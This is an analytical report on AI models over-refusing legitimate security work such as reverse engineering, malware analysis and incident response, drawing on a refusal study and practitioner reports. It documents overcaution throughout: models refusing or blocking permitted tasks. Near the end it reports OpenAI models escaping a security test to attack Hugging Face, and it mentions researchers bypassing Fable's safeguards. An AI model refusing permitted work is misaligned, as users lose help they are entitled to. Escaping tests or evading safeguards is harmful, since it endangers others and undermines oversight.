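| Machine code | `8D 04 BF 83 C0 03 C3` |
| Disassembled instructions | `lea eax, [rdi+rdi*4]`, `add eax, 3`, `ret` |
| Decompiled code | `return 5 * a + 3;` |

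A disassembler translates the bytes into instructions. The first adds the number of parcels to four times that number, which is a fast way to multiply by five. The second adds three, and the third returns the result. A decompiler produces something like source code, but the output doesn't show that `a` is the number of parcels. To find that out, a person has to look at the rest of the program, where the result may appear beside the word "delivery" on a checkout page. Real programs contain many thousands of such fragments. An AI model can read them quickly and suggest what each one is for, so people have started using coding agents for this work.

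Students take programs apart to learn how compilers and attacks work, often in capture-the-flag exercises, where players search a prepared program or system for a hidden piece of text. Malware analysts do it because they don't have the malware's source code. Developers of compatible software do it to learn how another program stores files or sends messages, and repairers do it to keep hardware working. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes owners who revived internet-connected devices that the manufacturers had abandoned, or put new operating systems on their smart TVs. Many used Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), an add-on for Claude Code and Codex. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that others used REA to study a 3D printer's network protocol.

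### Purpose, permission and contract

Disassembling a program normally involves copying it, so copyright law applies even if the person never distributes anything. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had disassembled Sega's cartridges to learn what a game needed to run on Sega's console, then written its own games. A US appeals court held that the disassembly was fair use because it was the only way to reach the unprotected, functional parts of the program and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. Another appeals court took a similar view of reverse engineering that year in *Atari v. Nintendo*. But Atari Games had obtained a copy of Nintendo's source code from the US Copyright Office under false pretences, and the court would not excuse its use of that copy.

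If a digital lock protects the program, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately prohibits breaking the lock. One exception covers people with a right to use the program who break the lock solely to make an independently written program work with the locked one, if the information they need was not already readily available. Another covers good-faith security testing authorised by the computer's owner or operator. The Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years. The current set, which runs until October 2027, includes good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices and running other lawfully obtained software on a smart TV. These exemptions protect the person who breaks the lock, but they don't permit anyone to distribute a tool for breaking it.

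The European Union's Software Directive of 2009 lets a lawful user observe, study and test a running program to work out the ideas behind it. It lets the user decompile the program for compatibility only if the information is needed to make an independently created program compatible, only the relevant parts are decompiled, and the results are not used to write a substantially similar program. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to the terms of the contract. A student who decompiles a commercial program out of curiosity therefore has a weaker legal position in Europe than one who learns by watching the program run.

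Whether reverse engineering is legal can depend as much on the software's licence as on the purpose of the work. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a licence term that forbade reverse engineering. In the EU, such a term has no effect where it would prevent the testing or compatibility work that the Directive allows.

The same request to decompile a smart TV's software can therefore be lawful or unlawful. An exemption covers an American owner who wants to install her own app, but not if she wants to copy the films behind the lock. A person who uses the same analysis to enter a stranger's TV over the internet may be committing a computer crime. Anthropic's usage policy draws a comparable distinction. Cornelißen notes that it bans looking for flaws in other people's systems without permission but does not rule out research on systems the user owns or runs. He adds that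 the classifier cannot apply that distinction because the task is the only information it has.

Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law has also relied on reverse engineering being difficult. The law generally permits it, and the time, money and expertise required have helped to separate it from copying and theft. AI systems can now extract a device's built-in software, decompile it and clone entire apps, which makes difficulty a much weaker safeguard. A provider that blocks such requests restores some of that difficulty, both for people who want to repair a product and for those who want to copy it.

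### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

OpenAI has handled binaries mainly by relaxing its restrictions for vetted users, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describe. Anthropic has changed its treatment of binaries from model to model. The technology site tbreak reported Anthropic's position in September, and Cornelißen reported its position in November.

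| Date in 2026 | Company and model | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Offers binary reverse engineering to vetted security professionals |
| May | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Refuses vetted users less often on malware analysis and binary reverse engineering |
| July | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Lists malware reverse engineering as benign |
| September | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Allows the search for flaws in source code but still blocks scanning binaries for flaws |
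| October | Anthropic, generally available models | Warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis |
| November | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | Still restricts the search for flaws in binaries |

Anthropic's statements are compatible in principle. A malware analyst wants to know what a hostile program does, whereas someone scanning a binary for vulnerabilities is looking for exploitable mistakes in an ordinary program. Cornelißen calls this scanning the core of reverse engineering, which overstates the overlap, since the owner of a 3D printer can work out its protocol without looking for flaws. But malware analysis and vulnerability scanning both begin with disassembling the program and tracing what it does with incoming data. If a user asks how a function checks the length of a message, the question fits either task, and a classifier may have to classify it before the user's aim is clear.

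Having a program's source code is a rough sign of permission to examine it, which is a plausible reason to treat source code more leniently than binaries. A person who has the source code often wrote it or works for the company that did, while anyone who buys the product gets the binary. But open-source code is available to everyone, and a company that has lost the source code of an old system has only the binary to examine.

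The restriction also doesn't reflect a lack of ability. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong security safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations doing defensive security work can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI's lists imply that unvetted users will get more refusals when they work on binaries, but do not show how many more. Even for vetted users, OpenAI still blocks password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. It says its access programme is also meant to support security education, so it does not regard reverse engineering as a subject only for professionals.

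According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as quoted by Cornelißen, capture-the-flag exercises, penetration testing and other offensive security work trigger a fallback "frequently, often on the first request". The documentation describes this as expected and says it does not mean Anthropic has flagged the account. Reverse engineering is a standard category in capture-the-flag competitions, so a student should expect the older Opus 4.8 to take over much of this work. Cornelißen suggests starting on Opus 4.8 to avoid a switch halfway through the analysis.

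### The rule against recreating games

Anthropic has restricted some work on existing games for a different reason, copyright. In late October 2026, it added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that a user found and published them. One allows Claude to build original games, games in an existing genre and games from the user's own designs. The other begins "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game" and applies even if the user renames the game. According to the user who found the rule, there is no setting to turn it off.

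*Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reports that Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change and explained that the usage policy prohibits using Claude to infringe intellectual property. Small developers may have wanted this kind of protection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* mentions extortionists who threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games before the developers could release their own.

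The rule also stopped legitimate work. Developers complained that Claude refused to help with their own projects, and Osmani later admitted that it had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". By 5 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, Anthropic had revised the rule so that Claude answers a request for a copy by offering to build an original game in the same genre. This helps someone learning to make a platform game, but it is less useful to a student who wants to rebuild a particular old game to understand how its programmers fitted it into a few kilobytes of memory.

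Parreno describes the rule's targets as illegal decompilations and ports. Decompiling a game is not illegal in itself, as the *Sega* case shows, and much depends on what the person does with the result. A port that carries the original code to another machine normally needs the copyright owner's permission, whereas Accolade wrote different games using what it had learned. The rule's wording covers only building a recreation and does not mention analysis.

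Tom's Hardware suggested that the same rule might explain why users were also having trouble with harmless reverse engineering. That is possible when the program is a game, but for a printer driver, the security classifiers are a much more likely cause.

### Reports about decompiled code

Complaints about blocked decompiling became common in the autumn of 2026. Koebler reports that one discussion among REA users began with the complaint "Claude is refusing to decompile anything", and that several people replied that they had the same problem. Since September, users have also reported false alarms on Claude Code's issue tracker. Cornelißen mentions one user analysing a network driver for his own 3D printer and another working on a retro game. He found no reply from Anthropic that specifically addressed reverse engineering.

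The consequences can be worse on Codex. Some users reported warnings or account restrictions after asking it to reverse engineer hardware or even their own code. One user, log4j, reported a ban for "cyber abuse" after working on Samsung TVs, and said the work was only local reverse engineering and didn't exploit any flaws. If that is accurate, OpenAI banned log4j for work that would probably only have caused Claude Code to switch to an older model. OpenAI may have had other information about the account, which outsiders cannot check.

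Koebler argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. The game rule somewhat supports this argument, because Anthropic introduced it to protect intellectual property. The evidence is weaker for TVs and printers. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X in October that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. Cornelißen found no official statement confirming this. But OpenAI acknowledges in its Codex documentation that legitimate security work, and even unrelated activity, can trigger a safeguard.

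Some security consultants have switched to open-weight models such as GLM, which they can run without a provider's classifiers. Koebler expects more reverse engineering to move to these models, and worries that this will put the practice out of reach of many people who would benefit most from it. Cornelißen points out that changing models does not change what the user's licence and copyright law allow.

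ElEscarabajo, a user on Atlassian's community forum, made a similar complaint about Rovo, the workplace software company's AI assistant. The user reported giving Rovo's coding agent decompiled files from a commercial game and asking it to find the game's "server system and masking". A filter blocked the prompt as "Jailbreak/Prompt Injection", a label for attempts to override a model's instructions. Rovo also refused to explain code that the user was debugging in IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler. A question about web addresses in the code produced an error message, which could have been a technical fault. The user said Rovo had answered normally less than a month before.

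Others in the thread blamed updated safety filters or the mention of reverse-engineering tools but offered no evidence, and the filter's label suggests a different cause. The user's purpose is also unclear, since someone who asks about a game's servers may want to run a private server or cheat.

Reports like these show that blocks occur, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because people rarely post about requests that worked. Anthropic's published improvements don't provide a refusal rate either, and they aren't specific to binaries. According to tbreak, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer security interventions per Claude Code session on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Much of the improvement in Fable 5.1 may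 have come from work on source code, since Anthropic relaxed its restriction on that work but kept the one on scanning binaries.

*CyberDualEval* has the same limitation, because its explanation task asked models to find flaws in source code. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study based on requests from students in a cyber defence competition, did cover malware analysis and found that models refused 34.3% of those requests.

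## Requests from students in a cyber defence competition

Students defending a network under attack ask for help in their own words and for a real purpose, which synthetic test prompts can only imitate. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026), eight researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, collected 2,390 such requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. More than 200 American colleges took part in the 2025 season, according to *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025), an account by UTSA, which hosts the contest. In the final, ten teams each ran the network of a fictional biotechnology firm and served its customers while professional attackers tried to break in. Some members of the winning team had done no security work before that season.

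The competition setting is good evidence that the students had honest purposes, but the models saw only the text of the requests. The paper prints only one refused request in full, and that request is less clearly defensive than the setting suggests. Its writer wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for use in a competition try-out. That is reasonable training, but the program would probably count as high-risk under Anthropic's current categories. Some of the refusals in the study may therefore have followed the provider's rules.

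The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Each conversation consisted of one request and one reply. They searched the replies for typical refusal phrases and counted open refusals, soft refusals and uselessly vague answers all as refusals. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

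These three rates average 12.1%, so each model probably handled about a third of the conversations. The paper does not specify whether the models received the same requests, but the sets cannot have been identical, because 2,390 is not divisible by three. If the requests differed much, that may explain some of the gap between Claude and Llama.

### The number of requests behind each percentage

The researchers labelled the requests by keyword. A request counted as containing offensive terminology if it included any of eleven words, among them "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". Another eleven words and phrases, such as "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" and "our network", counted as signals of authorisation. The paper gives refusal rates for the resulting groups but not their sizes, which readers can estimate from the totals.

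| Requests | Refused | Implied number of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% | 118 |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| With a signal of authorisation | 21.8% | about 135 |
| Without a signal of authorisation | 11.6% | about 2,255 |
| With both | 50.0% | 10 |
| With an offensive term only | 28.7% | 108 |

Let *n* be the number of requests with an offensive term. Refusals in the groups with and without such terms must add up to 291:

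0.305*n* + 0.112(2,390 − *n*) = 291

This gives a value of about 121 for *n*. The published rates are rounded, and the only whole numbers that fit both of them are 36 refusals out of 118 requests with an offensive term and 255 out of 2,272 without one. The same method gives *m*, the number of those 118 requests that also carried a signal of authorisation:

0.500*m* + 0.287(118 − *m*) = 36

Here *m* is 10, so the 50% rate, which the researchers describe as the highest in the data set, represents five refusals out of ten requests. If the signal made no difference, ten requests picked at random from the 118 would still include five or more refusals about 15% of the time. The evidence could be even weaker if the same request went to several models, because the ten conversations might then represent only three or four different requests.

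### Offensive terms and the meaning of a request

The models refused requests with an offensive term 2.72 times as often as the rest. The comparison group was all the other requests in the collection, which nobody matched to the first group, although the abstract describes them as "semantically equivalent neutral requests". A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something riskier than a student with a firewall question. The terms also have innocent uses, since programmers write shell scripts and dump databases to back them up.

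A better test would change the wording of a request but keep the task the same. The paper's appendix introduces such a test for offensive terms, but its printed instructions for the rewriting model were to keep those terms and remove signals of authorisation instead. The appendix reports no result for offensive terms, so the effect of the words alone remains unmeasured.

Of the 291 refusals, 255 (88%) were also for requests that contained none of the eleven offensive terms. To find out what else might predict a refusal, the researchers used a language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained statistical predictors on either the embeddings or the keyword labels, and tested them on requests not used in training.

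They scored the predictors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Embeddings alone scored 0.827, while the labels for offensive terms and authorisation scored 0.572. Adding all the labels to the embeddings raised the score only to 0.842.

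Requests containing offensive terms were refused much more often than others, but the terms were too rare to predict refusals in general, so keywords scored low despite the large difference in refusal rates. A rule that predicts a refusal whenever such a term appears would catch 36 of the 291 refusals (12.4%) and wrongly flag 82 of the 2,099 answered requests (3.9%), giving an AUC of about 0.54.

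The researchers conclude that the models react to a request's resemblance to harmful material, not to particular words. They add that refused requests cluster together. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 12.3% of an answered request's. Both results suggest that something in the text beyond the eleven words matters. But an embedding also reflects a request's subject, style and vocabulary, and the researchers did not measure how close the refused requests were to known harmful ones. Near-copies, which the researchers do not mention removing, could also have inflated both results, because a predictor does better when it has already seen almost the same request.

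### Claims of authorisation

The study's most surprising result is that models refused 21.8% of requests with a signal of authorisation, but 11.6% of those without one. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. A simpler explanation is that students justify themselves when they know a request looks suspicious, so the riskier task would cause both the justification and the refusal.

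The keyword labels make the result harder to interpret. A student who writes "our network" is not necessarily claiming permission to do anything. The word "defender" also counts as a signal. The paper excludes PowerShell from its search for "shell" but mentions no exception for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. A team protecting Windows machines might well ask about Defender without claiming any authority.

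The rewording test addresses some of these problems. The researchers had a language model remove the signals while keeping the technical task, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about eleven fewer refusals on about 135 requests. In the printed example, the rewriting model changed "competition try-out" to "challenge" and "train our cyber athletes" to "enhance our skills", and Llama then answered in full.

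However, both the paper and a blog post by its first author, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describe rewording refused requests. If only those requests got a second try, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Models often give different replies to the same request, so some refusals would probably have disappeared without rewording. Resending the refused requests unchanged would have shown how many, but the paper reports no such control.

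*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, October 2026) gives better evidence that a statement of authority can backfire, though its controlled test concerns criminal law rather than security. The researchers gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, with and without an opening statement such as "I am a defense lawyer". Lawyers with confidential files use models of this size because they can run them on their own computers. The statements significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus, but not in Qwen 3, which refused almost nothing.

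The size of the effect also depended on the language. Adding a statement that the user worked for a national supreme court raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.6% to 25.0% in French, but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the same statement raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused 0.5% or less with or without it.

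The prompts stayed the same, so riskier tasks cannot explain these increases. The four conditions were no introduction, an introduction as a defence lawyer, an introduction as a supreme court employee, and an attempt to switch off the model's restrictions. None used an unrelated occupation, such as gardener, so the test does not separate the effect of legal authority from that of any personal introduction. For Gemma and Apertus, the legal introductions caused more refusals than the open attempt to remove restrictions. This fits poorly with the theory that models refuse because they mistake a claim of authority for such an attempt.

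Evidence from newer security models is mixed. When Saebo and colleagues added a line about a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 became less helpful on safe requests, but three other models barely changed. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that presenting a code-analysis task as security work led Opus 4.6 to refuse even when the code contained no malware, but each condition was run only five times.

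### Refusals by task and errors in counting them

The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer to make it harder to attack). They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. The paper does not give these group sizes either. The smallest group that could produce the 43.8% rate is 16 requests with seven refusals, though the real group may have been much larger.

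Keywords also determined the task labels. A request that matched several tasks got whichever label came first in a fixed list, so a question about locking down a server after a breach would count as incident response rather than hardening. The high refusal rate for hardening is also odd if the refusals happen because requests resemble attacks, since ordinary hardening advice involves switching off unneeded services and choosing safer settings.

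The method of counting refusals may be part of the explanation. The detector counted any reply containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. It would count a reply that tells a student to disable a service because it "could be used for" remote access, even though that reply gives the requested advice. In malware analysis, "potentially malicious" may be the correct answer. Replies about log analysis could contain the same phrase, yet none were counted as refusals, so the counting method can't be the full explanation unless there were very few log analysis requests.

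To check the detector, three of the researchers read 200 replies. The detector matched their majority verdict on 80% of them. It flagged 100 replies (50%) as refusals, while the readers counted 70 (35%), so it must have flagged 35 replies that the readers did not consider refusals and missed five that they did. By comparison, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human readers on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, and that a model trained to recognise refusals agreed on 96.3%.

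The researchers infer that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this depends on how they chose the 200 replies. They describe the sample as random, yet the detector flagged half of it and only 12.2% of the full collection. If they chose 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, the same error rates across the full collection would mean that about 102 of the 291 counted refusals were not refusals, and that the detector missed about 105 others. The overall rate would hardly change, but the comparisons between tasks and wordings would be less reliable than they look.

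Campbell calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and writes that degraded answers would raise the figure, although according to the paper it already includes them. He also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage in progress. Neither the post nor the paper gives figures for this effect, and the paper's 18.9% refusal rate for incident response is above the overall average.

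### Results from newer models

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the competition study on current ones. The nearest substitute is *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. It used 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site, which three security experts sorted into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. An AI grader classified the models' replies, and the experts confirmed its labels on a sample of 200.

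The eight models gave full answers to a subset of 25 benign questions 199 times out of 200. On the ambiguous questions, which often left the user's permission unclear, they gave 301 full answers and 76 limited ones out of 400. The models refused nine of the remaining requests, and provider filters blocked the other 14. Newer models therefore seem much more willing to answer ordinary security questions than one would expect from the 12.2% figure. However, the experts had discarded any question they could not agree on, whereas the competition collection included whatever students typed.

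Yang and colleagues also found that earlier turns in a conversation can affect the answer, which a test of single requests would miss. When they put two invented refusals of the same request earlier in the conversation, full answers to the ambiguous questions fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Benign questions were hardly affected, with 397 full answers out of 400. Working through a task in stages before asking for another version reduced full answers to benign requests from 199 to 180 out of 200. A student who has just been refused, or who is learning step by step, may therefore get less help than they would if they made the same request in a new conversation.

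Provider filters matter more when an AI agent looks for flaws by itself. *MobileCybench* (2026) reports that provider blocks interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with the newer Opus 5, both using Claude Code. It reports no such blocks in runs with two OpenAI models and one open-weight model, which used a different coding tool. *Defensive Refusal Bias* had predicted that refusals would be especially damaging for agents, which may be unable to rephrase a request or ask a person for help. The Opus 5 results partly support this prediction. The block was the last step in 31 of the 42 interrupted runs, and only seven of the 42 still demonstrated a vulnerability. But looking for flaws differs from defending a network, and Anthropic blocks some of it on purpose.

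Agents may also refuse because a practice target looks real. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, set up 20 deliberately vulnerable dummy websites and gave them the addresses of real sites in government, health care, power and transport. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused to test them, while Opus 4.5 refused in 85% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 13%. Some models refused on the grounds that the address belonged to a real website. A teacher who builds a realistic exercise around a fictional hospital could have the same problem if the hospital's web address resembles a real one. Jones and colleagues do not conclude that a model should simply believe the user.

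### Refusals and the teams' scores

The researchers planned to rank teams by refusal rate and by competition score and correlate the two rankings. The paper describes this analysis in its methods but reports no result, so it does not show whether refusals lowered any team's score, or whether students rephrased the request, tried another model or solved the problem themselves.

The paper also argues that refusals favour attackers, who can choose unrestricted models or get round a model's safeguards, while defenders have to use what their organisation permits. This is plausible, but the data contain no requests from attackers. At the 2026 final, two of the professional attackers also used a commercial model, running Claude Code to organise and carry out attacks. It kept working while they were at lunch, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).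 Two of the study's authors, Dan Borges and Alex Levinson, were also on the attacking side.

Anthropic entered a defending team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little human help and finished seventh out of 11. The other ten teams were made up of eight students each. The Star does not attribute any of the result to refusals, and an agent can lose a point by misreading an attack as easily as by declining to deal with it.

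## Practitioners' reports of blocked work in 2026

In 2026, many security professionals who deal with real attacks published accounts of how refusals hindered their work, an effect that tests with prepared prompts cannot measure. Like the complaints about blocked decompiling, these accounts show that failures happen, but not how often.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out over a weekend. A malicious dataset ran the attacker's code on one of the company's machines. From there the agent stole credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers.

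The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The responders wanted AI agents to read it all, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading commercial models. It included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control servers, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

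The team then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, AI agents reduced days of work to hours, and running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company. It advised other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

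That first account named no provider. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that a longer account from 27 July named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The models therefore seem to have done some of it. The wording also suggests that the team received refusals rather than answers from an older model. That would fit the team's use of the providers' programming interfaces, where requests do not automatically fall back to an older model.

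These refusals look like mistakes, since Anthropic lists both log analysis and reverse engineering malware as benign. In the student competition, the three older models refused no requests about log analysis. The difference may be due to the material in the prompts, since a student can ask how to read a log without pasting in thousands of lines from a working attack. But Hugging Face's first account quotes none of the prompts, so some may have involved more than analysis.

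It is less clear how much the refusals delayed the response, if at all. Cisco's security research group, Talos, writes that changing models delayed it, but Hugging Face's first account mentions no delay. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, predicts that security chiefs will recognise the "response friction" before anything else in the case, but he doesn't estimate the hours lost. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem he recommends and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

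Lee also reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell stray test code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Better access to Claude might not have prevented that expense, because the evidence itself was confusing.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a security test. Lee writes that OpenAI was running them with reduced refusals. Before it knew whose models they were, Hugging Face had contrasted its own blocked work with an attacker "bound by no usage policy". The attacking models did face fewer restrictions than Hugging Face, but the case does not show a criminal gaining an advantage by choosing an unrestricted model.

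### Complaints about Claude

Complaints about Claude Code had begun to increase months earlier. In early April, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that the tool had started blocking exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days before. Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error every time. These were outright refusals, and they may have been deliberate, since Anthropic later classed exploit development as high-risk.

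*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a much more ordinary-sounding request that Claude Code refused later that month. Helton had asked it to identify interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The error message suggested switching manually to the older Sonnet 4. Programmers use hooks every day, but attackers can also abuse anything that runs code automatically, and Helton does not explain which patterns interested him. Anthropic accepted him into its verification programme a few days later.

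Users filed more than 30 complaints on Claude Code's issue tracker in April about refusals of apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register. One user said Claude would not process prompts in Russian. The count does not show whether the refusals affected very few users or a few thousand, and it would also rise if Claude Code gained users.

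Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that blocked security tasks or passed them to Opus 4.8. The company said at the time that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal". SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* collected early reactions. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote on X that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

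Neither comment makes clear whether the user got a refusal or an answer from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answered, the user probably lost little, since the older model could summarise a blog post well. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reposted a more specific complaint from Reddit. Its writer was doing software security research and said that every question went to Opus 4.8.

A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK also described fallbacks rather than refusals. In their tests, prompts containing ordinary defensive terms such as "CVEs" (catalogue entries for known software flaws) frequently fell back to Opus 4.8. The practitioner found far more false alarms on security prompts than the roughly 5% rate Anthropic had reported, but gave no count.

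Three days after the release, a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reported that security experts warned the shutdown could backfire. The model returned in July with a stricter classifier, so the June complaints are about an earlier version of the filters.

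Katie Moussouris responded to the new classifier in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Anthropic had admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, and Moussouris objected that such tasks are "the daily work of defense". She wrote that Fable 5 now fell back to Opus 4.8 on them, but she relied mainly on Anthropic's admission and described no blocked security session of her own. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities.

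Moussouris compares the restrictions to American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which led browsers and web services to ship weak ciphers that attackers could exploit. The comparison is imperfect because a weak cipher exposed everyone who used the browser, while a programmer whose request goes to the older Opus 4.8 can still find the flaw with that model or another tool. Her broader point is that flaws remain in software when a filter makes them harder to find. This matters most for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

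Fallback also depends on the older model answering the request. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the code editor Cursor's forum, developers of security applications complained that Opus 4.8 itself refused most prompts and had become almost unusable. They had applied for verification, but Anthropic referred them to Cursor, which was still working on access and planned to offer it to enterprise customers first.

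Reports about other providers are fewer and less detailed. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions a developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refused. The Batch's writer says in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that their team had an experience similar to Hugging Face's. OpenAI's Codex and Atlassian's Rovo have also drawn complaints, mostly over reverse engineering. Anthropic may attract more complaints because its filters are stricter, as the results of *CyberDualEval* suggest, or because more security specialists use Claude Code. The complaints alone don't show which explanation is right.

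### Students and teachers

Few of these reports involve learners. One student was preparing for Security+, an entry-level security certificate, and wanted Claude Code to extract text from textbook screenshots for a study guide. The student reported in a forum post, *Claude's Filters Are a Bit Over The Top*, that Claude's filter flagged the text as a possible policy violation. The student had bought the book and understood why security terms might look suspicious out of context. If the account is accurate, this was almost certainly a false positive, since Anthropic's benign category covers textbook material.

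The April complaints that SC Media summarises also included flagged teaching material and content from a security lab exercise. Lab exercises are more likely than textbooks to contain working attack code, so some of those cases may have been harder to judge. First-hand accounts from teachers are even rarer than those from students.

Teachers could provide better evidence because they know which tasks they have authorised. Syracuse University's *When AI Enters the Arena* describes a capture-the-flag contest in which Professor Endadul Hoque let 20 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. If organisers of such a contest saved every prompt and reply, they could calculate a refusal rate for legitimate exercises and see whether students who were refused solved the problem another way.

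Most published complaints come from professionals, many of whom were handling live attack material or looking for flaws. A learner who asks why an attack works usually sends a few lines of text and no malicious files. Yang and colleagues found that eight recent models fully answered benign questions like these almost every time. The Hugging Face case is therefore more relevant to a student who uploads a malware sample from a course than to one who asks how malware spreads.

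Students may also report a smaller share of the blocks they encounter than companies do. A beginner who gets a policy warning may assume she did something wrong and say nothing, while a company can publish an incident report that journalists will read.

### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos uses the Hugging Face case to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty", which it defines as the friction that arises when safeguards built for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Most security teams cannot afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one. If the model refuses to analyze a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand while the attack continues. Attackers avoid the penalty by running models with fewer restrictions or by removing the safety training from an open-weight model.

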